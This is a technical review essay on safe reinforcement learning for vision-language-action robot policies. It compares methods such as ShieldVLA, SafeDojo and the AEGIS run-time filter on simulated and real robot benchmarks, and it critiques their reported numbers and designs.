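Inside the safe region, nothing stops the policy from drifting towards a dangerous action. If pushing the vase aside shortens the route, reward updates make pushing more likely for as long as the average action remains safe. The gate responds only once the average action becomes unsafe. Two related methods are stricter. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) also maximizes reward in safe states and minimizes violations elsewhere, but in safe states it allows only actions that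 keep the robot safe. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) does the same for policies that learn by trial and error. In its simulated drone and aircraft tasks, this method performed best or nearly best, while a multiplier method allowed more unsafe behavior. ShieldVLA's looser version is easier to add to PPO, but its policies may end up staying near the edge of the safe region.

### Safety margins from images

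The critic needs a margin for every image, but a camera doesn't supply one. Tayal and Nambi get it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model that they use without further training. The model answers several questions about each image. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1, and each question has a fixed weight. For a small wheeled robot, the questions are how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether it is straight ahead (4), whether the robot is touching it (5), whether part of it is hidden (2) and how much room is left to maneuver (3). The weighted sum of the answers is the image's severity, which is at most 19.

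Suppose the answers for one image are 0.6, 1.0, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The severity is then 3 + 4 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 9.4. To turn such numbers into margins, Tayal and Nambi label each training episode once, as safe or unsafe, and copy that label to all its images. They then fit the probability that an image with severity $\rho$ comes from an unsafe episode:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \rho) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}}, \qquad \ell = -(a\rho + b).$$

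If the fit gave $a = 0.5$ and $b = -4$, the image above would have a margin of −0.7 and a 67% probability of being unsafe. An image with a severity of 2 would have a margin of 3.

Labeling each episode only once takes little work, but the label is copied to every image, and in an unsafe episode most of those copies can be wrong. If a robot brushes a door frame once in 300 steps, the other 299 images also count as unsafe, including those of an empty hall. After balancing the two groups, a margin of 0 therefore marks the severity at which an image is equally likely to come from a safe or an unsafe episode, rather than the point of contact.

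The severity scores only weakly separate unsafe images from safe ones. On the household navigation task, the model had an AUROC of 0.548. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher severity than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The copied labels explain some of this, since even a perfect judge of single images would disagree with many of them. For the wheeled robot, the AUROC on images from before contact was 0.512. It rose to 0.608 after a larger model looked at wrongly ranked pairs of images and suggested two more questions, about how close the obstacle's edge is and how much the obstacle overlaps the robot's footprint in the image.

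The household question about blind spots depends on what the robot saw earlier, which a single image can't show. The printed household prompt also begins with the statement that the simulator has detected a collision or violation. If every image came with this statement, it was false for most of them.

### Results in five simulated environments

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA on a simple simulated car (Dubins-VL), a wheeled TurtleBot, two Safety-CHORES tasks and a Franka arm that reaches around a cylinder. Their success rate counts only episodes in which the robot reached the goal without a violation. Each entry gives this rate, then the average cost per episode.

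| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.22, 2.66 | 0.32, 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot | 0.34, 14.6 | 0.54, 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 0.59, 1.82 | 0.68, 1.44 | 21% |
| Household fetching | 0.34, 8.98 | 0.49, 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka arm | 0.34, 13.4 | 0.45, 3.50 | 74% |

ShieldVLA had higher safe success and lower cost in every comparison. The average gain in safe success is 0.13, as Tayal and Nambi report. They also report a 57% reduction in cost, but the five individual reductions average 47.5%, and comparing total costs gives 55%.

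The comparison with SafeVLA seems fair, because SafeVLA's household costs here are close to those that Zhang and colleagues published. The gain in fetching is the most convincing household result. Across three training runs of ShieldVLA, the standard deviation for fetching was 0.04 in safe success rate and 0.58 in cost, both small compared with the differences between the two methods. For navigation, the cost difference of 0.38 is less than twice the standard deviation of 0.23, and SafeVLA has only one run to compare with.

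The policy listed as unconstrained should be a VLA fine-tuned on reward alone, like FLaRe, but its results resemble those of SPOC before any fine-tuning. Its fetching cost is 14.1, almost exactly the same as SPOC's, while FLaRe's was 43.4. Its success rates of 45% and 15% are also close to SPOC's ordinary success rates of 43% and 14%, which include unsafe successes. Comparisons with this policy probably exaggerate what safety training adds.

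Another baseline, VisionCBF, had a lower cost than ShieldVLA on household navigation (1.22), but a safe success rate of only 0.24.

The threshold $\delta$ needs tuning for each robot, and Tayal and Nambi used values from 0.05 to 0.2. On Dubins-VL, raising it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised the success rate from 0.42 to 0.46. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and the success rate was 0.41. These figures don't fit the main results, where the supposedly standard threshold of 0.2 gave a cost of 1.30 and a success rate of 0.32.

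#### Changed rooms and real robots

New colors and lighting raised ShieldVLA's fetching cost from 5.50 to 7.18, and SafeVLA's from 8.98 to 12.66. Under the same changes, ShieldVLA's navigation cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77. The gate can't have caused this drop, because the policy uses it only during training. Tayal and Nambi nonetheless attribute the drop to the gate acting earlier because the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

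*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the robot runs and leaves the policy unchanged. When an alarm suggests trouble, such as stalled progress, the method compares a few alternative moves. In six Safety-CHORES settings, this lowered cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. In one search for an apple, the original policy failed with a cost of 23; with the corrections, it succeeded with a cost of 11. However, the method never reconsiders a dead end that doesn't set off the alarm. A training gate has the same problem with any danger its critic misses.

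Nobody has tried either method on a physical robot. Tayal and Nambi expect that doing so would require recalibrating the image scores and choosing new thresholds. Chen and colleagues successfully used learned safety values to predict falls and collisions on a real humanoid, but they did not use the values to train its policy.

### The effect of the gate

To test the gate, Tayal and Nambi replaced it with a weighted penalty but kept the critic and the image scores. They did this only for the TurtleBot.

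| | Safe success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| Penalty with ShieldVLA's critic | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| ShieldVLA's gate | 0.54 | 6.90 |

Almost nine tenths of the reduction in cost came from the new critic and its scores, before the gate was added. The gate mainly improved the success rate. This doesn't confirm that penalties do harm in safe states, because the penalty in this test was $\max(0, -Q)$, which is already 0 wherever the critic rates the action as safe. The two versions differ mainly in dangerous states, where the penalty version still learns from reward. Mixing reward and safety near an obstacle probably gives the policy an unclear training signal.

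### Image scores against collision labels

A second test replaced the image-based margin with a collision label from the simulator (+1 when safe, −5 on collision). Each entry again gives the safe success rate, then the cost.

| Environment | Collision labels | Image scores |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | 0.31, 2.80 | 0.54, 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.65, 1.60 | 0.68, 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.60, 7.14 | 0.49, 5.50 |
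| Franka arm | 0.25, 1.20 | 0.45, 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that collision labels ruined performance in three of the four environments, but the table shows a large drop in only two. In those two, the labels also cut cost by more than half, so the image scores produced riskier policies there. Unlike a graded margin, a collision label changes only on impact and doesn't show the critic how close an obstacle is, which may be why the gate closed too early.

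The results were reversed for fetching. Collision labels produced clean successes at a higher rate than image scores (0.60 against 0.49), but also a higher average cost. At most 40% of the episodes with collision labels incurred any cost, so their average cost must have been at least 17.9. The corresponding minimum for image scores is 10.8. An owner who wants to avoid any accident might prefer collision labels, while one more worried about long runs of accidents might prefer image scores.

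The case for image scores is therefore mostly practical. They need one label per episode, and no contact sensor.

### Safety gains without anticipation

Lower cost after adding image scores doesn't prove that the scores detect danger in advance. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested such scores in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to compare each scene with descriptions such as a car driving smoothly in its lane or about to crash. The policy itself did not receive the images as input. A good match with the safe descriptions added a small bonus to the task reward, and the average match with the dangerous ones was included in the update of a Lagrange multiplier.

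They called an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit. The table gives the share of such episodes.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, small map | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium traffic and map | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Dense traffic, large map | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement in dense traffic has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. But when Tetteh and Fleming retrained the CLIP version with the same settings and five new runs, the rate was 27.6%, which makes the gain much smaller. Some cars may also have been safer because they hardly drove. In dense traffic, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

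The multiplier can't explain the improvement. Over 8,572 updates, the CLIP term never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and limit was typically about 15. Averaging the scores over a whole round of training also discards their timing, so even a perfect warning signal would have been useless in the multiplier.

Tetteh and Fleming looked for early warnings in the 1 to 40 steps before each collision on a simulated racetrack. None of the CLIP scores rose before a crash, and if anything they were lower, since all 96 comparisons came out below 0.5 on the same scale as the AUROC above. The test is limited because none of the racing policies completed even the first stage of the track, and the researchers didn't repeat it in the traffic settings.

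ShieldVLA is less exposed to this problem. It feeds each score into the critic at the step where it occurs, and the critic can learn to anticipate contact from scores that only detect it, as it does with the vase. Still, an AUROC of 0.548 leaves it unclear how much the images contribute on the household tasks. Shuffling the scores among images and retraining would test this. If the results barely changed, something other than the images would be responsible for them.

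### Two kinds of harm in one margin

ShieldVLA merges harm to objects and harm to the robot earlier than SafeVLA does, before either reaches the critic. Its household questions follow SafeVLA's five categories, with weights of 3 for corners, 2 for blind spots, 4 for fragile items, and 5 each for precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment. A robot wedged in a corner against something it can no longer see gets a severity of 5, the same as one that has knocked a bowl off a ledge. The weights are generally higher for harm to objects, whereas SafeVLA's summed cost comes almost entirely from robot collisions. ShieldVLA also adjusts $\beta$ using a single limit for both kinds of harm.

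To separate damage to objects from damage to the robot, each episode would need a label for each kind of damage, and each label would need its own calibration. This would give two margins, $\ell_{\text{object}}$ and $\ell_{\text{robot}}$, each with its own critic. This setup is inferred from the design, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Checking both critics would not be enough to keep the gate reliable. Imagine a corridor with a shelf of glasses on one side and a rough wall on the other, too narrow for the robot to clear both. The object critic rates entering as safe, because the robot could scrape along the wall. The robot critic also rates it as safe, because the robot could brush along the shelf. Each assumes a different way of continuing, and no single way avoids both kinds of harm. The gate would therefore need a third critic, trained on the worse of the two margins at every step:

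$$\ell_{\text{joint}}(s) = \min\left(\ell_{\text{object}}(s),\ \ell_{\text{robot}}(s)\right).$$

This margin is negative whenever either kind of harm occurs, so a good score on one can't offset a bad score on the other. The separate critics would still be useful after the gate closes, when the robot has to move away from danger. If each kind of harm had its own weight and cost limit, training could penalize whichever one was over its limit more heavily. If the robot is already in the corridor and some damage is unavoidable, the two weights determine whether it scrapes its arm or breaks the glasses, so the owner should choose how to balance them.

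## Learning to avoid collisions inside a world model

A policy that learns by trial and error learns about collisions by causing them. An action gets a high cost advantage only if episodes that include it have higher costs than others, so training needs many episodes with collisions and many without. SafeVLA's training for finding objects took 15 million simulation steps, or at least 25,000 episodes. If the policy had been as careful throughout training as it was in its final tests, it would still have accumulated about 46,000 cost points, mostly for steps in contact with furniture or walls. Collisions also become harder to learn from as the policy improves, because fewer episodes contain them. Once only one episode in 100 contains a collision, a batch of 16 episodes has an 85% chance of containing none.

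Learning by trial and error on a real robot would cause enough collisions to wreck the robot and its surroundings. *SafeDojo*, from June 2026, avoids this by training the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after a given series of actions. The robot never carries out those actions, so training causes no damage.

The method still needs some collisions, because its world model and contact classifier learn from recorded simulator episodes. There are 1,500 episodes for each group of four tasks, and half of the episodes contain collisions. The policy then trains without causing any more. When the SafeDojo team trained a SafeVLA policy on the same benchmark, that policy went through 4,282 unsafe episodes. For tasks on a real robot, the team added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and recorded no real collisions.

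### From proposed actions to reward and cost

The policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter VLA that outputs eight actions at a time. Each action is a small hand movement plus a gripper command, and eight actions cover 0.4 seconds at the benchmark's rate of 20 commands per second.

The contact classifier takes a compressed version of the latest images and the eight actions the policy proposes, and outputs a contact probability for each step. The world model, which the team fine-tuned from the video generator Wan 2.2, predicts the eight camera frames that would follow. A second classifier scores each frame from 0 to 1 for whether the task looks complete. The policy then proposes its next eight actions from the predicted images, and the cycle repeats for up to 240 steps, or 512 in long tasks.

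The world model bases each prediction on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. To make it more robust to these errors, the team froze the input frames in 5% of the training samples.

The reward for a predicted trajectory is the average success score over all its frames, which favors finishing early. The cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities:

$$c = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{\text{16 riskiest steps}} p_{\text{contact}}.$$

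Averaging over every step would give short accidents a low cost. Contact that is certain for 16 steps out of 240 would have a cost of only 0.07, whereas here its cost is 1. The drawback is that contact lasting 160 steps also has a cost of 1. Contact that is certain for three steps has a cost of 0.19, just under SafeDojo's limit of 0.2. A policy could therefore brush against an obstacle in every episode and stay within the limit, although the benchmark would count each of those episodes as a collision.

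### Group-relative policy optimisation

PPO needs a critic to estimate advantages, and for a large VLA the critic can be a second network of similar size. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first used to train language models on mathematics problems, does without one. It samples a group of trajectories from the same starting point and compares each total reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

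$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Every action in a trajectory gets the same advantage, which is used in PPO's clipped objective. This assigns blame coarsely, since ten seconds of careful movement before a collision get the same penalty as the collision itself. But over many groups, the careful movements should also appear in trajectories that end well.

SafeDojo uses groups of 16. It normalizes reward and cost separately and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$:

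$$\hat A_i = \hat A^r_i - \eta\,\hat A^c_i.$$

Suppose a group contains only four predicted trajectories of a robot reaching for a bowl behind a milk carton, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The rewards and costs in this example are invented.

| Trajectory | Reward | Cost | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes through the carton, gets the bowl | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.18 | 1 | 0.98 |
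| Goes around, gets the bowl slightly later | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Stays clear, gets the bowl very late | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.78 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Hits the carton, never gets the bowl | 0 | 0.9 | −1.18 | 1 | −1.38 |

Training makes the first two trajectories more likely by almost the same amount, even though one hits the carton. The average cost is 0.5, so $\eta$ rises by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.015. If later groups were the same, the first trajectory's advantage would become negative after about 65 updates, and SafeDojo trains for only 20 to 100.

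A group also gives no safety signal when all its trajectories are equally bad. If all four hit the carton for 16 steps or more, every cost is 1 and every cost advantage is 0, so the update depends on reward alone.

### When trivial differences count as much as collisions

Now suppose the carton is well out of the way, and the four costs are 0.012, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.012. Differences this small are probably noise in the classifier. But dividing by their standard deviation, 0.001, still produces cost advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the policy gets the same update as it did when two of the trajectories hit the carton.

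The alternative is to subtract the weighted cost from the reward first and normalize the result. This table compares the final advantages.

| Trajectory | Separate, real collisions | Separate, trivial differences | Combined first, real collisions | Combined first, trivial differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Second | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Third | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.78 |
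| Fourth | −1.38 | −1.38 | −1.42 | −1.18 |

When the costs are combined with the reward first, trivial cost differences have almost no effect, and real collisions put the second trajectory clearly ahead of the first. The multiplier $\eta$ eventually corrects the separate version, because it falls while the average cost is below the limit. In this example $\eta$ would need about 21 updates to reach 0, and the noise keeps its full weight until then.

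SafeDojo took the separate version from Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, who argue strongly for it. If reward and costs are combined first, the effective weight on each normalized cost is

$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of cost $k$ within the group and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the combined score. Raising the multiplier for one cost changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the weight of the reward and of every other cost. Girgis and colleagues regard this as a distortion of the multipliers. In the example with trivial costs, though, it reduces the effective weight from 0.2 to 0.0008, which is what one would want.

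They acknowledge that separate normalization doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained problem, but they don't discuss trivial cost differences. They had less reason to, because each cost in their experiments records only whether a trajectory broke a rule, so any difference within a group reflects at least one real violation. If one trajectory in 16 breaks the rule, its cost advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 if half of them do, so rare violations get extra weight. Trivial differences become a problem when the cost is a predicted probability, as in SafeDojo.

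The experiments favor separate normalization. In a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery to recharge, combining before normalizing pushed violations close to zero even with small multipliers, and the results varied more between runs. On a driving benchmark, separate normalization raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 in real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in synthetic ones. However, PPO with critics and multipliers avoided at-fault collisions more often than either version of GRPO, in 98.6% of real scenes compared with 95.7% for separate normalization. GRPO takes less compute, but these results don't suggest it's safer.

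A lower bound on the standard deviation would keep normalization from magnifying trivial differences. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) uses one for managing a hybrid vehicle's battery. Part of that bound is proportional to the average size of the returns, which would hardly help here because the costs are as small as the differences between them. A tenth of the average cost would be 0.0011, almost the same as the standard deviation. A constant bound of 0.05 would work better, shrinking the cost advantages from 1 to 0.02. SafeDojo's formula adds a constant to the standard deviation, but the paper doesn't give its size, and such constants are usually just large enough to prevent division by zero.

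### SafeLIBERO and its run-time filter

SafeDojo's simulated tests use SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks for a Franka arm. On Level I the obstacle stands near the object the robot has to pick up, and on Level II it blocks the arm's path. Each task has 50 episodes per level, for a total of 1,600. A collision doesn't end the episode, so unlike LIBERO-Safety, SafeLIBERO can count unsafe successes, in which the robot completes the task despite a collision.

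The same paper introduces AEGIS, a filter that requires no training and corrects a VLA's actions while the robot runs. A vision-language model first identifies the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and places another around the robot's hand.

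The correction relies on a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Here $h$ is the distance between the two ellipsoids. AEGIS chooses the action $u$ closest to the policy's own action that doesn't shrink the distance too fast:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10h.$$

At a distance of 1 cm, the hand may approach at no more than 10 cm per second. If the policy commands 20 cm per second towards a bottle and 5 cm per second sideways, AEGIS halves the approach speed and doesn't change the sideways motion. The permitted speed falls to 0 as the gap closes, so the ellipsoids never touch.

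That guarantee holds only if AEGIS picks the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The design itself makes the second condition doubtful, because AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of the surface points as likely errors before fitting the ellipsoid. AEGIS also doesn't protect the rest of the arm. Hu, Liu and colleagues name all of these problems as causes of the remaining collisions.

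The AEGIS filter also acts late. If the hand's top speed is 20 cm per second, as the published motion model suggests for movement along one axis, the filter changes nothing until the hand is 2 cm from the obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) notes that filters of this kind can cause long detours or leave the robot stuck. Its method instead corrects the next ten actions together while the policy is still generating them. In tasks with two objects to place, this method succeeded 76.75% of the time, compared with 43.75% for AEGIS, but it received exact obstacle positions from the simulator.

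### Opposite results for AEGIS

AEGIS made policies safer in both papers that report its effect on SafeLIBERO, but it improved task success in one and greatly reduced it in the other. These figures are averages over both levels. The collision rates in the last row are averages of SafeDojo's results for individual tasks.

| Test | Success without AEGIS | Success with AEGIS | Collision-free without AEGIS | Collision-free with AEGIS |
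|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Liu and colleagues, hand moves without turning | 50.9% | 68.1% | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues, all movements | 57.8% | 67.5% | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| SafeDojo | 52.1% | 32.8% | 67.3% | 85.0% |

The papers used different policies, which probably explains much of the contrast. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5, which hit something in more than four fifths of its episodes. Many of those collisions ruined the task, for example by knocking an obstacle onto the target, so preventing them also raised success. The SafeDojo team had already fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on collision-free demonstrations in the same scenes. That policy collided much less often, so AEGIS could help less and could still do harm.

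On Level I of the task of putting a bowl on a stove, the policy alone succeeded in 92% of episodes and avoided collisions in 86%. Adding the AEGIS filter raised collision avoidance to 98% but reduced success to 38%. At most 14% of the original episodes needed correcting, so the filter must have made the policy fail in many that were already safe. It may have picked the wrong object or overestimated the obstacle's size. Hu, Liu and colleagues also describe how a correction can move the hand to a position that is rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, from which the policy can't recover. A policy that handles unfamiliar positions badly would fail this way more often.

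Two other studies also suggest that AEGIS's low score as a baseline is weak evidence against run-time filters in general. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) applied AEGIS to a small policy with 10 million parameters and got a safe success rate of 26.6%, with many episodes running out of time, after excluding about a fifth of the benchmark as impossible to complete safely. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to π0.5 and supplied the obstacle's true starting position. Its safe success rate averaged 63% on Level I and 56% on Level II, higher than SafeDojo's on both levels. The policies differ, so these results don't settle which approach is better.

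Such filters also have trouble when objects move. When Park, Zhang and colleagues added moving obstacles, the filter that located the obstacle only once had a safe success rate of about 26%. Their version, which tracks objects continuously, reached 56%.

### Safe success on both levels

The SafeDojo team trained every method on Level I only. WMPO and WoVR also train policies inside world models, but on task reward alone.

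| Method | Success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Success, Level II | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.12% | 39.00% | 52.12% | 43.38% |
| AEGIS | 32.38% | 28.50% | 33.13% | 30.50% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.12% | 39.88% | 52.12% | 43.25% |
| SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| WMPO | 60.62% | 44.88% | 55.75% | 46.12% |
| WoVR | 50.62% | 37.62% | 50.12% | 44.00% |
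| SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 57.00% | 49.62% |

SafeDojo leads SafeVLA by 66 of 800 episodes on Level I, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the tests, but by only one episode on Level II.

Most of the Level I gain comes from completing more tasks. SafeDojo avoided collisions in 72.8% of all episodes and SafeVLA in 71.3%, and about 17% of each method's successes involved a collision. SafeDojo's collisions were shorter, though, with an average of 10.6 contact steps per episode compared with 16.1 for SafeVLA. On Level II, SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often, in 75.9% of episodes compared with 73.8% for SafeDojo.

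The benefit of the cost is clearer in the comparison with WMPO, which has no such cost. WMPO avoided collisions in 64.4% of Level I episodes, and 26% of its successes were unsafe.

SafeDojo's gains over SafeVLA also depend on the type of task. They are large when the robot picks up objects from varying places (51.5% against 34.5%) or picks up different objects (49% against 35%). In the long tasks, SafeDojo's safe success rate is 34%, the same as imitation's, as one would expect if prediction errors build up over 512 steps.

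SafeVLA may have been at a disadvantage. It got the same number of updates as SafeDojo, at most 100, while Zhang and colleagues trained the original for about 3,700. The batches aren't directly comparable, but a method that learns from episodes in the actual simulator could well need more updates. SafeDojo also trains a separate policy for each task, whereas WoVR had to handle four tasks with one policy.

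### The multiplier's starting value

The team tested SafeDojo's components on a single Level I task, picking up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish. Every version they tested started with a multiplier of 0.3.

| Version | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 48% |
| Without the contact classifier | not given | 38% |
| Without the task reward | 3% | 3% |
| Without constrained GRPO | 40% | 34% |
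| With a fixed multiplier | 68% | 46% |

Adjusting the multiplier changed safe success by only 2 percentage points, or one episode in 50. The starting value mattered far more, with safe success rates of 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 helped as much as having a contact classifier.

This is because the multiplier hardly moves in so short a training run. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a cost between 0 and 1, it can rise by at most 0.04 per update and fall by at most 0.01. SafeDojo's developers therefore still had to tune the weight by hand, and they chose 0.2 using one of the tasks on which they then reported results. Longer training or a higher learning rate might make hand-tuning unnecessary, but longer training would also give the policy more time to exploit errors in the world model.

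### Trials on a Franka arm

For the real-world test, the team placed a box directly in the arm's path in five tasks: moving a bowl to a plate, picking out an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks with one arm, and stacking blocks with two arms. They ran ten trials of each method per task.

| Method | Completed, of 50 | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 |
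| AEGIS | 9 | 8 |
| PPO, reward only | 18 | 7 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
| SafeDojo | 35 + 3 unsafe = 38 | 35 |

WoVR completed nearly as many tasks as SafeDojo, but it hit the box in two thirds of its successful trials, while SafeDojo hit it in 3 of 38. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it's good evidence that a cost learned from simulated collisions can still work on a real arm, at least with one box-shaped obstacle.

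SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA is harder to interpret. It grew from 8 percentage points in simulation to 34 on the real arm, but the paper doesn't specify where SafeVLA and PPO did their trial-and-error training for these tasks. If that training took place only in the simulator while SafeDojo's world model learned from demonstrations in the real scene, SafeDojo's training covered more of the test conditions.

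### Predicted contact and real contact

SafeDojo's constraint applies to predicted collisions, so a policy can satisfy it and still hit things in the simulator. In the bowl task from the component tests, the selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2. The policy with the same success rates in the main results hit the obstacle in 28% of its test episodes, and those episodes averaged 31 contact steps. If each contact had lasted at least 16 steps, the true average cost would have been 0.28, well over the limit. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that the predicted cost doesn't establish that the real constraint holds.

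The contact classifier had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97 on recorded episodes kept out of its training, far above the 0.548 of ShieldVLA's image scores on household navigation. But AUROC depends only on ranking. A classifier that gave every contact a probability of 0.15 and everything else 0.01 would have a perfect AUROC, yet no collision, however long, would exceed the limit. Training also steers the policy towards actions the classifier rates as safe, including any unsafe ones it misclassifies, and recorded episodes from other policies may contain few such actions. A simple check would be to run the policy in the simulator periodically and adjust the limit to the measured contacts.

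The contact labels also don't measure force, and neither do SafeVLA's costs. More detailed labels might not help much, because pressing gently and pressing hard can look identical on camera. A classifier would probably need readings from the robot's joints or wrist to tell them apart.

The labels also don't separate damage to objects from damage to the robot. Touching a milk carton and striking something heavy enough to bend the gripper both count as 1, while a strained joint or an arm that hits itself doesn't count at all. The method of Girgis and colleagues already allows several costs, each with its own multiplier, so SafeDojo could use one classifier for damage to objects and another for damage to the robot. The simulator could supply labels for both. Normalizing the costs separately would keep the more frequent robot cost from outweighing the object cost, but it would also worsen the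 problem of trivial differences. Objects are damaged so rarely that in most groups the object costs would differ only by noise, and normalization would give that noise as much weight as a broken glass unless the standard deviation had a lower bound.
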